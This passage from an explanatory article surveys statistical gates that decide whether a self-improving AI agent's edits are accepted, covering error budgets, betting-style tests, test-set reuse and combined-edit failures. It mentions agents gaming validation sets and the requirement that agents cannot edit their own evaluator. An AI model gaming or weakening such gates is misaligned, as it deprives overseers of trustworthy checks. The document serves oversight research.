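and all the allowances together come to 0.05. The chance of at least one wrong acceptance is then at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent.

| Test | Allowed chance of a wrong acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 33 |
| 10th | 1 in 3,290 |
| 100th | 1 in 329,000 |
| 1,000th | 1 in 33 million |

The first ten tests use 94% of the budget, so a change tested on the hundredth attempt needs far stronger evidence than it would have needed at the start, even if it is the agent's best idea.

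### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues built the Statistical Gödel Machine around such a budget. It requires statistical evidence instead of a proof. The version they published in October 2025 used the schedule above, and most of the new experiments in their revision use a similar one, 0.05/[k(k+1)].

The procedure separates the search for a change from its confirmation. The agent may use any search method and screen candidates on development data. Once it has chosen one, the system freezes the candidate, the current version, the scoring method and the sampling rule. The system reserves the next allowance before collecting any confirmation data, then compares both versions on newly sampled tasks. It installs the candidate only if the results pass the test at the level set by that allowance. Failed and interrupted attempts still use up their allowances, and restarting the program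 must not reset the count. The agent must also be unable to edit the evaluator, the confirmation data or the record of allowances used.

If each test is valid at its own level, the chance that the system ever accepts a change that doesn't improve the chosen score is at most 5%, even though each candidate may depend on every earlier decision. This bound does not guarantee that the system will accept any changes.

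### What the budget costs in missed improvements

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 histories of 40 rounds each, in which the system chose how finely to divide an interval when approximating 36 integrals. When the system adopted every change that looked better on eight trial tasks, 76.5% of the histories included a harmful change. With the budget, none did, and the final success rate was 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but the system needed about nine times as many comparisons. A separate 5% test for each candidate, with no overall budget, worked equally well with slightly fewer comparisons. When the integrals had to be more accurate, the system adopted no harmful changes even with the eight-task screen.

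The difference was clearer in a second simulation, where many proposals were worthless. With separate 5% tests, 3.4% to 4.0% of the histories included a wrong acceptance, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% under the budget. But nearly all the wrong acceptances that the budget prevented were of changes with no effect, and it also blocked useful changes. When the available improvements were small, the system accepted about 0.3 good changes per history under the budget, compared with 1.3 under separate tests. The test accepted a typical small improvement 28.7% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the level left for the tenth test. At that level, no test limited to 512 observations could have accepted it more than 14.6% of the time.

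The new trial on a real learning system tested two attempts to retrain an image classifier. The first improved accuracy by 11.9 points in the confirmation test, and the system accepted it. The second scored 0.4 points higher on development data but then won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the system kept its existing version. Wu and colleagues no longer count some of their earlier results as certified improvements, because the published bounds did not support that claim. None of these experiments involved an agent's harness.

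They also prove that, under certain conditions, a system with such a budget will accept only a finite number of changes, however long it runs. One condition limits how strong the evidence from a single attempt can be. Collecting more data for later tests may avoid this limit. Starting a fresh budget would also let more changes through, but the original lifetime guarantee would no longer hold.

### Why peeking spoils an ordinary test

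A budget works only if each test has its stated error rate. An ordinary 5% test does when developers fix the number of tasks in advance and look at the result once. If they check after every batch and stop when the result looks good, each check is another opportunity to get a good result by chance. Ten equally spaced checks raise the false-alarm rate of a standard 5% test to about 19%, and with unlimited checks it approaches 100%.

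An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate no matter how often someone checks the results. The version in PACE works like a betting game that starts with 1 unit of imaginary money. The gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and ignores any task on which both succeed or both fail. On each remaining task, it bets half its money that the new version succeeded. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the new version is no better than the old one, the game is at best fair, and Ville's inequality implies that the chance of the money ever reaching 20 units is at most 1/20. The gate can therefore check after every task and accept the change as soon as the money reaches 20.

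Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5^8 is about 25.6. Under the error budget, the same game requires 9 straight wins for the first test, 20 for the tenth, 32 for the hundredth and 43 for the thousandth. A large improvement can still pass late in the series, but a small one that wins 55% of the comparisons would usually lose money at these stakes, so the gate would need smaller bets and many more tasks.

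PACE applies the 5% limit to each candidate separately and sets no limit for the whole run. ZayxShawn acknowledges this and found that correcting across rounds sometimes blocked the one real improvement. The calculation at the start of this section therefore still applies to PACE in the worst case.

### Why reusing one test set spoils it too

An anytime-valid test doesn't correct for reusing the same tasks. If an agent learns which tasks it failed and designs its next edit around them, the edit may work only on those tasks, so a bet on them is no longer fair.

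*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate, REUSE, that shows the agent only its accept-or-reject decisions, never scores or individual results. The agent's next proposals can then depend on the test set only through those decisions. The number of possible decision histories is large but finite, so the gate can divide its error budget among all of them. With eight candidates per round and three acceptances, there are about 80 million possible histories by round 100.

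Even when the budget is divided this finely, the evidence required grows only with the logarithm of the number of histories. Suppose the old and new versions differ on 10% of tasks and the test set has 2,000 tasks. By Sun and colleagues' formula, with a total budget of 5%, the smallest improvement the gate can reliably detect is about 2.7 percentage points in the first round and 6.0 points in round 100. With 10,000 tasks, the figures are 1.2 and 2.7 points.

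One experiment tested the REUSE gate with a model that adjusted a program for classifying forest cover, over 200 rounds in each of 30 runs. With 2,000 test examples, a gate that kept the best-scoring candidate accepted about 390 changes, of which 75 were not real improvements, while REUSE accepted about 96, all of them real. The final gains were almost identical, at 7.04 and 7.02 points, so the false improvements did little lasting harm.

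A gate that split its budget evenly and ignored reuse also made no false acceptances, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra correction was necessary. That gate gained only 2.35 points, probably because REUSE uses more of its budget early, when large improvements are easier to find.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark reuse often causes less overfitting in practice than worst-case theory predicts. The amount of overfitting depends on what the agent can see. In stress tests described in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), agents that could see individual validation examples and were told to maximise their scores aggressively found strategies that did not work without access to those examples.

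### Limiting the share of bad changes

Someone who can tolerate a few bad changes may prefer a gate that rejects fewer good ones. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) limit the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptably bad, which they call the false evolution rate. Their gate, TRUST, uses an anytime-valid test whose allowance depends on the remaining budget and grows with the number of changes already accepted. A language model decides how much of the budget to allocate to each candidate, and the guarantee holds even if it allocates the budget poorly.

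TRUST also requires better results on tasks it has used before. The proof assumes that reuse makes an unacceptable candidate look better by no more than a chosen amount, but Gao and colleagues have no way to determine that amount from data.

They compared gates on three benchmarks with two models, which gave six settings. The agent could edit the harness's prompts, memory, routing and workflow. Each setting had five runs of 30 rounds, and the table averages each gate's results over all six.

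| Gate | Gain in points | Accepted changes that did not help | Useful proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (better of two versions) | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% |

The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine's gate accepted only three changes in total across all runs. With 200 validation tasks per benchmark, a strict lifetime guarantee prevented almost all progress. The gate that accepted any change that raised the score gained nearly as much as TRUST, but its performance fell further than TRUST's during the runs.

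TRUST's permissive settings allowed 30% of accepted changes to be unacceptable, and a change counted as unacceptable only if it lowered the score by at least ten points. An agent could therefore lose nine points several times without violating the guarantee, although the measured losses were much smaller. Wu and colleagues describe the same danger in medical prediction models, where repeatedly approving slightly worse versions can cause a gradual decline known as bio-creep.

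### When an edit changes the agent's future tasks

An edit can also change which tasks the agent later faces, for example by making users trust it with harder work. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, adds a correction for this to the Statistical Gödel Machine. The gate runs both versions on the same tasks and computes

lower bound on the gain − ε × W₁

where W₁ measures how far apart the two versions' scores are, and ε represents how strongly an edit affects the tasks that follow. The gate admits the edit if the result is no worse than a small tolerated loss. Each test gets a shrinking share of a total error budget.

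This correction requires a known limit on ε. Sengupta also acknowledges that nobody has proved the whole method safe when an agent proposes its own edits and those edits change its tasks. The gate may refuse every edit indefinitely. Sengupta left the gate out of the live coding experiments because it took too long, so the gains in those experiments (four and five solved tasks out of 52) are not evidence that the gate works.

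### Changes that are safe only separately

Accepted changes can also harm the agent in combination. In the Self-Healing Harness experiments, for example, one agent got worse as it accumulated approved rules. A gate that compares each candidate with the current version tests it alongside all the older changes, but only on the tasks in the test set, which may never trigger the dangerous combination.

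*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one edit to a prompt adds Bob to a group of authorised users and another edit adds a bank account to the agent's memory. Each edit is harmless alone, but together they let Bob use the account, because an existing rule gives the group access to it.

They looked for such failures in an agent based on Qwen3-32B, without planting any malicious edits. They found 43 pairs of changes that were safe separately but unsafe together, and 18 unsafe triples in which each change and each pair was safe. In simulated banking tasks, 22 of 157 suitable pairs failed together, compared with 19 of 1,243 pairs on a broader benchmark. The risk therefore depends heavily on the task.

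Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With 100 stored versions each of prompts, memory and tools, there are 1.03 million ways to combine items from two or three of these groups. The researchers instead use a monitor that tracks likely interactions and, before the agent acts, checks those that have become active. It ran a safety check on 20% to 34% of the actions and left a failure rate of at most 1.3%. This form of runtime validation can catch a combination that no earlier test included.

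### Limits on what the system can become

These gates use a good score on a sample of tasks as evidence of how the system will do on new ones. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) find that whether self-modification breaks this connection depends on the capacity of everything the system could become. They measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the available rules can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers.

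In one example, a learner classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can match any labels on d + 1 points. Raising the degree never worsens the best possible fit to the existing data, so a system that values both fit and flexibility may keep raising it. Eventually it can fit any labels, including random ones, so a good fit is no longer evidence that it has learned anything.

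One proof shows that a learner can keep a guarantee covering every possible distribution of data if and only if the set of all rules it could reach has a finite VC dimension. If the VC dimension is infinite, no fixed amount of data is enough for every distribution, and a better training procedure cannot change that. This is a worst-case result, so a particular system with an infinite VC dimension may still learn well.

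One proposed gate accepts a change only if it meets two conditions. The change must improve the validation score by more than the measurement error plus a fixed margin, and the new version must belong to a family whose capacity the developers limited before seeing the validation data. Developers can then reuse that data for any number of edits, because the error bound covers the whole family at once. If each accepted change must lower the error rate by at least two percentage points, and the lowest possible rate is 10%, a system that starts at 30% can accept at most ten changes. The guarantee also requires that the system cannot weaken the gate.

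Limiting a harness's size satisfies the capacity condition but is of little practical use. There are roughly 2^800,000 possible harnesses of up to 100,000 bytes, and by a standard statistical bound, measuring all of them to within five percentage points would take about 110 million independent tasks. REUSE needs far fewer tasks because it covers only the versions the agent could reach through the gate's decisions.

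A cautious gate can also stop accepting improvements before the agent reaches a perfect score. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a gate that accepts a change only if the gain on tasks the agent used to fail exceeds the largest loss the gate allows on the others. Suppose an agent fails 5% of its tasks and the gate allows an average change of five points on the rest. Once the agent's score reaches 95.25%, or somewhat less because of measurement error, the gate cannot confirm any further improvement. A gate that measures the actual losses from each proposed change can confirm improvements beyond that score.

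### Unmeasured harms and changing use

A certificate covers only what the score measures, and even if the score counts unauthorised deletions, rare ones can barely change the average. A change that completes one more task in every hundred but deletes a customer's files once in 10,000 conversations could easily raise the score. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't limit catastrophic losses.

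Developers could test separately for deletions this rare, but under the 3/n rule each change would need about 30,000 trials without a deletion. Sun and colleagues' guarantee does not yet cover safety or cost, which they leave for future work.

A certificate also applies only to the kind of tasks in the test set. Cai and colleagues extend their guarantee to tasks that change over time by subtracting the accumulated drift from the certified gain. If new tasks replaced 5% of the old ones, a certified gain of four points could disappear. Developers need an upper limit on the drift to make this deduction, and few can know in advance how their users' requests will change.

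An agent can cause this drift by improving. If it gets better at long jobs, users will bring it longer ones. A test set of ten-message conversations, like the planner's tests in the trim_history() example, will then resemble its work less and less.
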